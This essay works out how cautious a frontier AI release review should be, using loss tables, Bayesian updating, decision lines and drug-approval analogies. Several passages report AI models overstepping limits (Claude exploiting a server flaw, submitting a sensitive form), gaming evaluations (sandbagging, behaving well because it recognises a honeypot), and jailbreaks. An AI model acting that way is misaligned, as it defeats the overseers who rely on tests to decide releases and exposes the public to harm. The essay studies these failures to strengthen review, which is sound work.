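# How cautious an AI release review should be: the costs of wrong clearance and missing verdicts, and how to combine reviewers

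## What a release review decides and how it can go wrong

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can write software, explain a chemistry paper or operate a computer. This breadth makes it hard to judge before release, because it has no short list of intended uses to test, as a medical device does. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that its capabilities depend on the context, the prompts and the tools that people connect to it.

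A release review decides, from test results and other evidence, whether a developer may deploy a model and on what conditions. The conditions can differ for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as a single model with different safeguards. Fable, for general use, has extra protections that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. An unsafe model is therefore one that poses more risk, under the planned safeguards, than the stated limit allows. The same trained network could be safe behind strong filters and unsafe without them.

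### What reviewers look at, and who signs

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause it unaided. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. The most common threats in them were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. A typical finding is therefore that a model is above or below a threshold. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons but not to novel ones, partly because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

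Alignment audits examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Auditors look for deception, sabotage and signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In safeguard tests, testers attack the protections around the model, for example with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into complying with requests it should refuse. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. Given this result, a reviewer should probably assume that some jailbreak exists and try to learn how much harm it would permit and how hard it is to find.

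Some evidence comes from incidents outside planned tests of the behaviour in question. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, but incidents can still change an overall judgement. In the card for Fable and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by earlier incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

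Developers mostly run these reviews themselves, and their executives sign them. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Since April 2026, according to the policy's changelog, the trust has also been able to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

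The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the work similarly. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That version may be replaced, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, still includes the advisory group and the committee. It also requires one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

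Final authority over a release varies by company. METR's comparison shows that it rests with the chief scientist at Cohere and with the board or its risk committee at Naver. Outside testers contribute evidence but can seldom block a release. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, and to state how far third parties were involved, but it doesn't require them to get permission. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed making outside testing mandatory and letting regulators block releases.

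### Three verdicts and two states

Under Meta's policy, as described in METR's comparison, a leadership team studies a model's remaining risk and then approves the model, requires further mitigations, or requests more testing or information. These are nearly all the ways a review can end. Approval clears the model, while requiring further mitigations blocks it in the form proposed. A request for more testing or information means the evidence is not yet enough to decide, and if the review stops there, it ends without a verdict.

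The model itself is either safe or unsafe, whatever the reviewers conclude. Three verdicts and two states make six possible outcomes.

| Verdict | The model is safe | The model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Correct clearance | **False clearance** |
| Block | **False block** | Correct block |
| No verdict | **No verdict**: a missed clearance | **No verdict**: a missed block |

A false clearance occurs when a review clears an unsafe model. Much of the harm falls on people outside the company who had no part in the decision. A false block occurs when a review blocks a safe model. Users then lose whatever good the model would have done them, and the developer loses revenue. A review ends with no verdict when the evidence is too weak either to clear the model or to block it. The review then falls short whether the model is safe or unsafe, although nobody can tell at the time whether it should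 have cleared the model or blocked it.

The grid is a simplification, because risk comes in degrees and a model may stay well within the limit for biological weapons while exceeding the limit for cyberattacks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it is an open problem how to add up separate risks and whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. The grid can be used for a single risk or for the total, but someone must state the limit beforehand, because the limit determines which column a model belongs in.

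The bottom row belongs in the table because ending without a verdict does harm of its own. If it were treated as harmless, a review that never decided anything would count as perfect, since it would make no false clearances or false blocks. Yet the testing would have used staff time and computing power, and users would still be waiting. Delay also matters among close competitors. Amodei called a six-week postponement of training substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies, according to Mathur, and a delay to release loses a developer time in the same way. If the model is unsafe, the review has also failed to identify it. How much harm follows depends on the default, meaning what happens to the model when there is no verdict. The default may be a hold, a limited release, or a release with stronger safeguards.

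### Why finding nothing differs from showing safety

Researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tasks in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. The Naptime project team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. Without any retraining, the model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities at the first attempt and 100% when it had several. The 5% was a correct measurement of the model with poor tools, but a reviewer who relied on it would have underestimated what an attacker with good tools could do.

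Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that capability tests give lower bounds. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right method. OpenAI's framework likewise treats any one-time capability test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Alignment audits have a similar weakness. Auditors can set up a honeypot, a situation in which the model could do harm apparently unobserved. Bad behaviour there is evidence of misalignment, but good behaviour may only show that the model recognised the trap.

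For these reasons, a failed search cannot prove safety, but it can still provide some evidence of it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, evaluators who are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities could assess the risk of misuse, though they doubt that current evaluations come close to this. A clean result is more reassuring when the search was more likely to find a problem if one existed.

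To show that a model is safe, a developer needs an argument that also covers what the tests could have missed. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call a document that makes such an argument a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an aspiration, because the way new capabilities emerge makes the same rigour hard to achieve for AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) somewhat resembles a safety case. It argues for graded claims, such as that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and lists limitations beside them, including the possibility that models notice evaluations more often than the company believes. In the Fable 5.1 card, by contrast, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence" of a jailbreak of critical severity. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create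 a false sense of safety.

### From a test result to a probability

The following example uses invented numbers to compare a thorough search with a weak one. Suppose that before a test, the reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the model is unsafe (the prior probability).

It is easier to update odds than probabilities. The odds are the probability that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe:

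prior odds = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

Now the test comes back clean. The likelihood ratio measures what that result is worth: how probable the result is if the model is unsafe, divided by how probable it is if the model is safe. Say that 30% of unsafe models would pass this test and 90% of safe ones would. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.90, or about 0.33. Multiplying gives the new odds, and dividing these by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability:

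posterior odds = 0.053 × 0.33 ≈ 0.017

posterior probability = 0.017 / 1.017 ≈ 1.7%

The posterior is the probability after taking the evidence into account. Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 are unsafe, and 15 of those pass. The other 950 are safe, and 855 of those pass. So 15 of the 870 models that pass are unsafe, which is 1.7%.

In the GPT-4 Turbo case, the problem was the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that an unsafe model passes the test. If the testers' tools are so poor that 85% of unsafe models would pass, the ratio rises to about 0.94, and the same clean result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe only from 5% to 4.7%. The reviewers would learn almost nothing from this result, although the report might read the same ("we found no dangerous capability") as one from a test with better tools that taught them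 a good deal.

Evidence can also raise the probability that a model is unsafe. With the first test, 70% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones would fail, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises the probability from 5% to about 27%. This is alarming but far from proof, since most models that fail are still safe. More evidence may settle such a case. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability and, after further evaluations, concluded in *Path to Astra* that it had.

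A release decision depends on how probable each outcome is and how bad it would be. The expected loss of a verdict is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If correct verdicts cause no loss, the expected loss of clearing a model is the probability that it is unsafe times the loss from a false clearance, and the expected loss of blocking it is the probability that it is safe times the loss from a false block. If a false clearance caused a loss of 1,000 units, an arbitrary figure, clearing the model would have an expected loss of 50 before the clean test and about 17 after it. Failing to reach a verdict has its own loss, whether the model is safe or unsafe.

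### Conservatism and the two lines

Two reviews could both estimate a model's probability of being unsafe at 1.7% and still reach different verdicts, because one might clear models at or below 2% and the other only those at or below 1%. This cut-off is the clearance line, and a review with a lower line is more conservative. Lowering the line clears fewer unsafe models but leaves more safe ones uncleared.

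Conservatism in this sense is separate from pessimism about the model. A reviewer who began at 10% would be at about 3.6% after the same clean test, and would refuse to clear the model under the same 2% line because of that more pessimistic starting belief.

Developers seldom publish a clearance line as a number. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi discussed a later model in the same series and agreed with Anthropic that it had not reached the threshold for novel biological weapons, but complained that nobody could tell what higher score would have triggered it. A capability threshold differs from a clearance line, but the complaint applies to both. If the line is unstated, an outsider cannot tell whether a model cleared because the evidence was good or because the reviewers had become more tolerant. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety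 margin for uncertainties such as weak testing, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often fail to include one.

The block line is a separate setting, the probability of being unsafe at or above which the review blocks the model. A model that falls between the two lines gets no verdict. The model that failed its test, at 27%, gets no verdict if the block line is 50% and is blocked if the line is 20%. The review with the lower block line is no more conservative about clearing, though people might call it stricter, since neither review would have cleared this model. Lowering the block line turns some cases of no verdict into blocks, and some of those blocks will be false. Whether it also prevents harm depends on what happens by default to models without a verdict. If they stay on hold, the public is already kept from using them and a block adds no protection, but if they get a limited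 release, a block could stop an unsafe model from reaching its first users.

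## Putting costs on each outcome

To compare verdicts by their expected losses, reviewers need a cost for each of the six outcomes. A loss table lists these costs for a safe model and for an unsafe model. The table below is a worked example in arbitrary units, and its numbers are not estimates for any real model.

| Verdict | The model is safe | The model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | F = 1000 |
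| Block | B = 50 | 0 |
| No verdict | W = 10 | W = 10 |

If we think of one unit as the loss from keeping a useful model from its users for a week, a false clearance is as bad as 1,000 weeks of delay, a false block as bad as about a year, and a review that ends without a verdict as bad as ten weeks.

A correct verdict can still involve losses, even though the table gives it a zero. When a review rightly blocks an unsafe model, the developer loses revenue and users go without a tool they wanted. But no verdict can change which column the model belongs in, so reviewers only need to know how much worse each verdict is than the right one in the same column. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses the same differences to compare wrongly stopping an innovation with wrongly allowing it. Multiplying the whole table by ten would also change nothing, because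 only the ratios matter. Here F is 20 times B and 100 times W.

### The cost of a false clearance

F is an average, since an unsafe model may never do serious harm. Suppose one in a hundred unsafe models would cause a disaster worth 100,000 units after release, and the other ninety-nine would do no serious damage. F would then be 1,000.

Putting a cost on an outcome starts with establishing how severe the harm could be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain that a severity scale can measure deaths, injuries or economic damage, or can refer to an event that might lead to them, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. They note that the probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate than that of the final harm, but that it is harder to decide what probability is acceptable.

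Exposure matters too, but the number of users is a poor measure of it. Kaivanto distinguishes users who follow the developer's instructions from careless ones and malicious ones, and adds that malicious outsiders can take over careless users' accounts. A model with a million harmless users may be less dangerous than one with a thousand users if a few of the thousand want to attack a power grid. Such an attack can also harm people who have never used the model.

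F also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. If people use the model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off. The developer can't do this with published weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep and copy them. If harm built up at the same steady rate in both cases, an API closed after five weeks would do a tenth of the harm of weights that stayed in use for fifty weeks. Even an API release is only partly reversible, because closing the API wouldn't recall a stolen database or instructions that someone had already saved.

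An irreversible release also loses what economists call option value. A developer that publishes the weights today gives up the chance to decide later, when better tests exist. Kaivanto adds this lost opportunity to the cost of wrongly allowing a harmful innovation. He also cites work by Gollier and colleagues showing that, when people expect to learn more and some steps are irreversible, greater scientific uncertainty can justify more caution at the start. A review of published weights should therefore use a higher F than a review of the same model behind an API, so each proposed form of release needs its own loss table.

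### The cost of a false block and of no verdict

Some of the benefits people lose through a false block are protective. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help a hospital fix them before criminals exploit them. Koessler and colleagues give a similar example from chemistry, where the ability that helps scientists develop medicines could also help terrorists develop toxins. Reviewers who count only the harmful uses will set B too low.

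Precaution can also create new risks. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers turned to substitutes. Kaivanto recounts that some of these proved toxic in animal tests, and that the substitutes could add to global warming and cost many times more, slowing the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Blocking a model could have a similar side effect if its users moved to a less safe one. This cost arises whether or not the blocked model was safe, so it belongs in both cells of the block row, though the example leaves it out.

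Pressure from competitors is harder to count. The worst part of a block for a developer may be losing customers to a competitor, but much of that loss is a transfer within society, since the competitor gains the revenue and the customers still get a model. The loss to society is whatever the customers lose by using a worse product, plus any extra danger from the competitor's model. There may also be indirect harm, because developers who fear falling behind may spend less time on safety. But if every developer treated the race as a reason to clear its own models, the race would speed up. It seems better to leave lost market share out of B and count only the harm to users and the public.

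W covers the delay and the work of the review. In the example, a review that ends without a verdict might hold a model back for seven weeks and use staff time and computing power worth another three units. W is the same in both columns because the example assumes that the public can't use the model while it is on hold. If the default were a limited release, the cost would be higher for an unsafe model. W also grows with time, and a year-long hold would be about as bad for the users of a safe model as a false block.

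### Getting numbers from people

Few people can put a number on how bad a disaster would be, but many can compare two options. A reviewer might therefore state the longest delay they would accept to avoid a 0.01% chance of the disaster. If the answer is ten weeks, they consider the disaster as bad as 10 / 0.0001 = 100,000 weeks of delay. If one in a hundred unsafe models would cause it after release, F is 100,000 / 100 = 1,000, as in the table.

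The interviewer can check the answer by asking the question again with a different probability. Someone who accepts ten weeks to avoid a 0.01% chance should accept one week to avoid a 0.001% chance. If they say five weeks instead, the implied F is 5,000 rather than 1,000. The reviewer may find small probabilities hard to judge or may strongly dislike risk, and the interviewer should find out which. Until then, the interviewer should report F as 1,000 to 5,000 rather than choose either figure.

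Researchers have used this kind of comparison in medicine. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, drew on a survey in which heart-failure patients weighed the benefits of hypothetical devices, such as longer life or more physical activity, against higher risks of death or complications. The researchers used these preferences to derive two losses, one from approving a device that doesn't work and one from rejecting a device that does, so patients didn't have to state either loss directly.

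### Borrowing risk limits from other industries

Regulators in other industries have already decided how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators in many industries must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

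Such a limit mainly helps define which models are unsafe, but it can also imply a cost for a disaster. Suppose a regulator requires ten more weeks of safety work whenever the chance of a disaster is above 0.01%, and that this work would remove nearly all of the risk. At the limit, the regulator treats ten more weeks of work as about as bad as a 0.01% chance of disaster, which again makes the disaster as bad as 100,000 weeks of work. Under the "grossly disproportionate" rule, the figure would include a deliberate margin for caution.

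Aviation's numbers don't transfer easily to AI. One failure per billion flight-hours amounts to a chance of about 1% over ten million hours, so the limit means little unless you know how much flying there is, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues also consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for a risk limit to decide a release by itself. They recommend that companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base release decisions mainly on those thresholds. This approach helps companies treat different risks consistently. If the limits for biological weapons and cyberattacks both use expected deaths or dollars, a company can notice when it is accepting ten times as much risk from one as from the other.

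### Using ranges and checking whether they matter

Kaivanto doubts that anyone can credibly identify these costs for a general-purpose model, because its possible uses are open-ended. Fixing the form of release answers only part of this objection. But reviewers don't always need exact costs. They can take a range for each cost and check whether the best verdict changes within it.

The model that passed its test in the earlier example has a 1.7% probability of being unsafe. The table shows the expected loss of each verdict for this model as one cost changes at a time.

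| Costs | Clear | Block | No verdict | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 1000, B = 50, W = 10 | 17.2 | 49.1 | 10 | No verdict |
| F = 300 | 5.2 | 49.1 | 10 | Clear |
| F = 5000 | 86.2 | 49.1 | 10 | No verdict |
| B = 25 | 17.2 | 24.6 | 10 | No verdict |
| B = 200 | 17.2 | 196.6 | 10 | No verdict |
| W = 20 | 17.2 | 49.1 | 20 | Clear |

For this model, reviewers don't need to argue about B, since an eightfold change in it doesn't change the verdict. F matters only if it might be below about 580, where clearing becomes the best choice. W deserves more attention than it would probably get, because doubling it also changes the verdict. Reviewers should vary the costs together as well as one at a time, since two small errors can combine to change a verdict that neither would change alone.

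### How drug approval handles the same problem

Drug regulators face a similar problem with much better data. They can approve a drug that doesn't work, which resembles a false clearance, or reject one that does, which resembles a false block. The conventional approach fixes the chance of approving an ineffective drug at 2.5%, whether the illness is mild or fatal, and then makes the trial large enough to detect an effective drug, usually with about 80% probability.

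Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the figure would be if it depended on the harm from each mistake. The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. By cost they mean harm to the health of current and future patients, which they estimated from data on the burden of each disease in the United States. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, sets out their formula. With even odds that the drug works, the total cost is proportional to

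c₁Nα + c₂Nβ + c₁n + c₂nγN

Here α is the chance of approving an ineffective drug and β is the chance of rejecting an effective one. c₁ and c₂ are the harms per patient from these two mistakes, N is the number of patients the decision will affect, and n is the number in each arm of the trial. The first two terms are the expected harm from a wrong decision. The third is the harm to trial participants who receive an ineffective drug, and the fourth is the harm from making everyone else wait for an effective one. γ is the fraction of the benefit that each additional participant delays. A larger trial reduces the first two terms and increases the last two.

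For a trial of fixed size, the best choice is the one that minimises c₁α + c₂β. Grieve works through a trial for restless legs syndrome with 64 patients in each arm. If a wrong approval is three times as costly as a wrong rejection, the best error levels are 3.6% for wrong approvals and 15.3% for wrong rejections. With equal costs, his formula puts both at 7.9%. At 20 to 1, the ratio of F to B in the loss table, it gives 0.7% and 36%. So with the same evidence, greater caution about false clearances means blocking many more safe products.

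The results for real diseases differ widely. For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues put the best error level at 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times the conventional 2.5%. Most patients with advanced disease will die soon without a new treatment, so they lose little by trying a drug that fails. For prostate cancer, the best level is 1.2% to 1.5%, which makes the conventional level too lenient. An earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

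Chaudhuri and colleagues used patients' own preferences and reached figures much closer to convention, 3.2% for a hypothetical heart-failure device and less than 2.5% for riskier devices or more risk-averse patients. Device makers and the FDA funded that work, and employees of both helped write it. This is a reason for some care, although the researchers published a spreadsheet in which anyone can change the assumptions.

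These studies rely on simplifications, including a 50% chance that a drug works, which a reviewer with better information should replace. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods treats the prior as information from before the study rather than as a personal belief. A bigger difficulty for AI is that there is no equivalent of burden-of-disease tables for model releases. The two cases also differ morally, because a patient with pancreatic cancer both takes the risk and stands to benefit, while someone who dies in an attack that a model made possible may have gained nothing from the model.

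### A lenient review attracts worse applicants

So far the calculation has treated the quality of the applicants as fixed. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* that it depends on the test. Suppose a trial costs a company C and approval would earn it R. If the regulator approves a fraction τ of ineffective drugs, a company that knows its drug is ineffective has an expected profit of τR − C from a trial, which is positive whenever τ is greater than C/R. If a trial costs 1 and approval earns 100, ineffective drugs become profitable to submit once their chance of approval exceeds 1%.

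The supply of weak candidates could be enormous. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 abandoned compounds for every drug that reaches the final phase of trials. They suggest setting τ at about a quarter of C/R, which in their model keeps ineffective drugs below 25% of approvals. They then apply the model to a simplified version of the FDA's two-trial standard, under which an ineffective drug has a 0.0625% chance of approval, and assume the trials cost $50 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, at most 1.25% of approved drugs would be ineffective, and at $10 billion the limit is 12.5%. At $100 billion the model no longer guarantees any limit, because a company could expect to make $13 million by testing a drug it knew didn't work. The standard is therefore stricter than necessary for ordinary drugs and too lenient for the most profitable ones.

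The model assumes that an ineffective drug earns as much as an effective one, although insurers may refuse to pay for it and patients may sue. Companies also dislike risking large sums. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends the analysis to risk-averse applicants and uncertain rewards, both of which affect who applies.

The argument applies to AI with some changes. If a review cost a developer $10 million and a release earned it $1 billion, C/R would be 1%. The test in the earlier example gave 30% of unsafe models a clean result, so if the review cleared every model with a clean result, the developer would have a strong financial reason to submit a model it believed to be unsafe. Developers don't have thousands of abandoned frontier models to try, but they can submit revised versions of the same one, and they have already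 paid for its training. The 5% prior therefore depends partly on how strict the review is. If the review became more lenient, the share of submitted models that are unsafe would probably rise, and a calculation that kept the prior at 5% would underestimate the harm.

### Can catastrophe be traded against delay?

Some people would reject the loss table because they think no amount of convenience or profit can compensate for a chance of mass death. Strong versions of the precautionary principle come close to this view. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, as Kaivanto describes it, called for precautionary measures even before science has fully established cause and effect, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and did not mention costs. A still stronger version would prohibit an activity until scientific evidence shows that the feared damage will not occur.

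These views conflict with the continuity axiom, which expected-loss calculations assume. Under this axiom, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. If A is a release on time, B is a week's delay and C is a catastrophe, then a release on time with some small chance of catastrophe is as good to them as the delay. A person who refuses every such gamble, however small the chance of catastrophe, has what psychologists call a protected value, and their F in the loss table would be infinite.

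If F were infinite, a review could never clear a model. Even a tiny probability that the model is unsafe would make the expected loss of clearing it infinite, and no test can reduce that probability to zero. The same rule might also forbid blocking the model, because if there is any chance that it would have helped to stop a pandemic, blocking it also carries a chance of catastrophe.

Kaivanto replies that weaker forms of precaution fit into a table of costs. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". He interprets this as a comparison between the cost of wrongly allowing an activity and the cost of wrongly stopping it. The best policy is to stop the activity without waiting for better evidence if wrongly allowing it would cost far more, to let it go ahead if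 wrongly stopping it would cost far more, and to wait and monitor in between. The same model covers a weak "innovation principle", which requires regulators to count the benefits lost by intervening. Advocates of a strong version, who would allow almost any innovation until someone proves serious harm, make the opposite mistake from advocates of strong precaution.

This reply should satisfy people who are cautious because they believe F is very large, since they can enter a very large number. It won't satisfy someone who believes that a company has no right to impose even a small risk of death on strangers who never agreed to it, because raising F doesn't address the lack of consent. A partial compromise is to combine the loss table with a fixed limit on risk, as British nuclear regulators do. Reviewers then weigh the costs only if the risk is below the limit, since no benefit justifies a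 risk above it.

### Who should set the costs

A developer is badly placed to choose F, because it earns the revenue from a release while outsiders bear most of the harm. Suppose a developer would bear only a tenth of F, or 100 units, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The developer's expected loss from clearing the model with a 1.7% probability of being unsafe would then be 1.7, well below the 10 from ending without a verdict. It would even prefer to clear the model before the test, when the probability was 5%, because its expected loss would be 5 rather than the 50 it would face if it bore all of F.

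Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits on risk. They also want companies to fix the acceptable level in advance, because a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to judge its risk acceptable. They acknowledge that a company unable to move the limit may instead lower its estimate of the risk. Whoever sets the costs should therefore also be able to check the probabilities.

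Regulators are biased in the opposite direction. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece about the FDA, points out that newspapers write about patients who die from a bad drug, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". An AI regulator would probably feel the same pressure to set F too high and B too low. Public consultation and surveys like the one of heart-failure patients could help, if they included people who would bear the risk without using the model.

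A regulator could reasonably set the risk limit and a range for F after consulting the public, with developers supplying evidence about the cost of delay. Interest groups will still dispute the figures. If no regulator is willing to do this, a developer could publish its own loss table before testing starts, so that outsiders would notice if it lowered F after a disappointing result.

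## Turning costs into decision lines

Once reviewers have a loss table, the best verdict depends only on p, the probability that the model is unsafe. Each row of the table gives an expected loss:

clear: pF = 1000p

block: (1 − p)B = 50(1 − p)

no verdict: W = 10

As p goes from 0 to 1, the loss from clearing rises from 0 to 1,000, the loss from blocking falls from 50 to 0, and the loss from ending without a verdict stays at 10. Clearing is therefore best when p is very low, and blocking when it is very high.

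The clearance line is the point where clearing and no verdict are equally good. Clearing is at least as good when pF ≤ W, and dividing by F gives

p ≤ W/F = 10/1000 = 1%

The block line comes from the same comparison between blocking and no verdict. Blocking is at least as good when (1 − p)B ≤ W, which gives

p ≥ 1 − W/B = 1 − 10/50 = 80%

Neither of the two models tested earlier gets a verdict under these lines, because the one that passed is at 1.7% and the one that failed is at 27%. From a prior of 5%, reviewers would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.19 or lower to clear a model, and about 76 or higher to block one.

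With a block line of 80%, reviewers hold a model that is 70% likely to be unsafe rather than block it. A hold protects the public just as well and has a loss of 10, while blocking has an expected loss of 15 because there is still a 30% chance that the model is safe.

F appears only in the clearance line and B only in the block line, so two reviewers who disagree about how bad a false clearance would be can still agree on when to block.

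### When a review should always decide

The middle band exists only if the clearance line is below the block line, so W/F must be less than 1 − W/B. Rearranging gives

W < FB/(F + B) = 50,000/1,050 ≈ 47.6

To see where this limit comes from, suppose reviewers had to choose between clearing and blocking. The two expected losses would be equal when pF = (1 − p)B, which happens at

p = B/(F + B) = 50/1,050 ≈ 4.8%

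At that point both verdicts have an expected loss of 47.6, and at any other p the better verdict has a lower expected loss. So if ending without a verdict has a loss above 47.6, it is never the best choice, and the two decision lines merge into one at 4.8%. The review would then clear the model at 1.7% and block the one at 27%.

A higher W narrows the band from both sides. The lines are 2% and 60% at W = 20, and 4% and 20% at W = 40. If each week of delay counts as one unit, a hold of eleven months would eliminate the band.

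Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derived the same limit for programs that sort cases into two categories but may decline to answer. He calls FB/(F + B) the harmonic mean of the two costs, but it is half of that. Using the true harmonic mean, 95.2 here, would set the limit twice as high and keep the no-verdict option when it is no longer worthwhile.

### Chow's reject option and Yao's three-way decisions

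The rule predates AI safety. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system, such as a machine that reads printed letters, should refuse to classify an input. Engineers call this refusal the reject option. The name is confusing here, because Chow's "reject" corresponds to no verdict rather than to a block.

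Chow made two assumptions that a release review can't take for granted. According to Hu's *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011), he treated all errors as equally costly and all refusals as equally costly. He also assumed that the probabilities were completely known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that people usually lack this knowledge in real problems.

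If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs c, Chow's lines for two categories are c and 1 − c. If a false clearance and a false block each cost 50 and no verdict costs 10, then c is 0.2, which puts the clearance line at 20% and the block line at 80%. Raising the cost of a false clearance from 50 to 1,000 lowers the clearance line to 1% and leaves the block line at 80%. Hu gives the general formulas for unequal costs.

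The principle also works when harm varies in severity. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates Chow's rule for any measure of loss, which is to decline to answer when the expected loss of the answer reaches the cost of declining. Suppose a model has a 0.9% chance of being moderately unsafe, at a cost of 500, and a 0.1% chance of being extremely unsafe, at a cost of 10,000. Clearing it has an expected loss of 4.5 + 10 = 14.5, so it should not be cleared even though its total probability of being unsafe is exactly 1%. The average F for this model is 1,450 rather than 1,000.

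In *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, Yao reached a similar rule from rough set theory, which describes categories when the available information is too coarse to show exactly what belongs in them. The rule accepts a case, rejects it or defers the decision. Yao computes two thresholds from costs, and these express how much wrong acceptance and wrong rejection people will tolerate. Each of the six outcomes can have a different loss, but somebody has to supply those losses. Liu, Yao and Li name this as a main difficulty in applying the approach.

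Yao also sees the middle option differently from Chow. In Yao's *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions*, an undecided case may be investigated further with more detailed information. A release review could do the same, but W would then have to reflect what further tests might reveal as well as the delay.

### When the cost of no verdict depends on the truth

If the default is a limited release instead of a hold, W splits into two costs. Let u be the cost of no verdict if the model is unsafe and s the cost if it is safe. The expected loss from no verdict is then pu + (1 − p)s.

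Clearing is at least as good as this when pF ≤ pu + (1 − p)s. Moving the terms in p to the left gives p(F − u) ≤ (1 − p)s, and in terms of odds the two lines are

clear when p/(1 − p) ≤ s/(F − u)

block when p/(1 − p) ≥ (B − s)/u

Suppose a limited release has u = 300 and s = 5. An unsafe model would then do 30% of the harm of a full release, and a safe model's users would lose half as much as under a hold. The review should clear the model if the odds that it is unsafe are 5/700 or less, and block it if they are 45/300 or more. These odds correspond to probabilities of about 0.7% and 13%.

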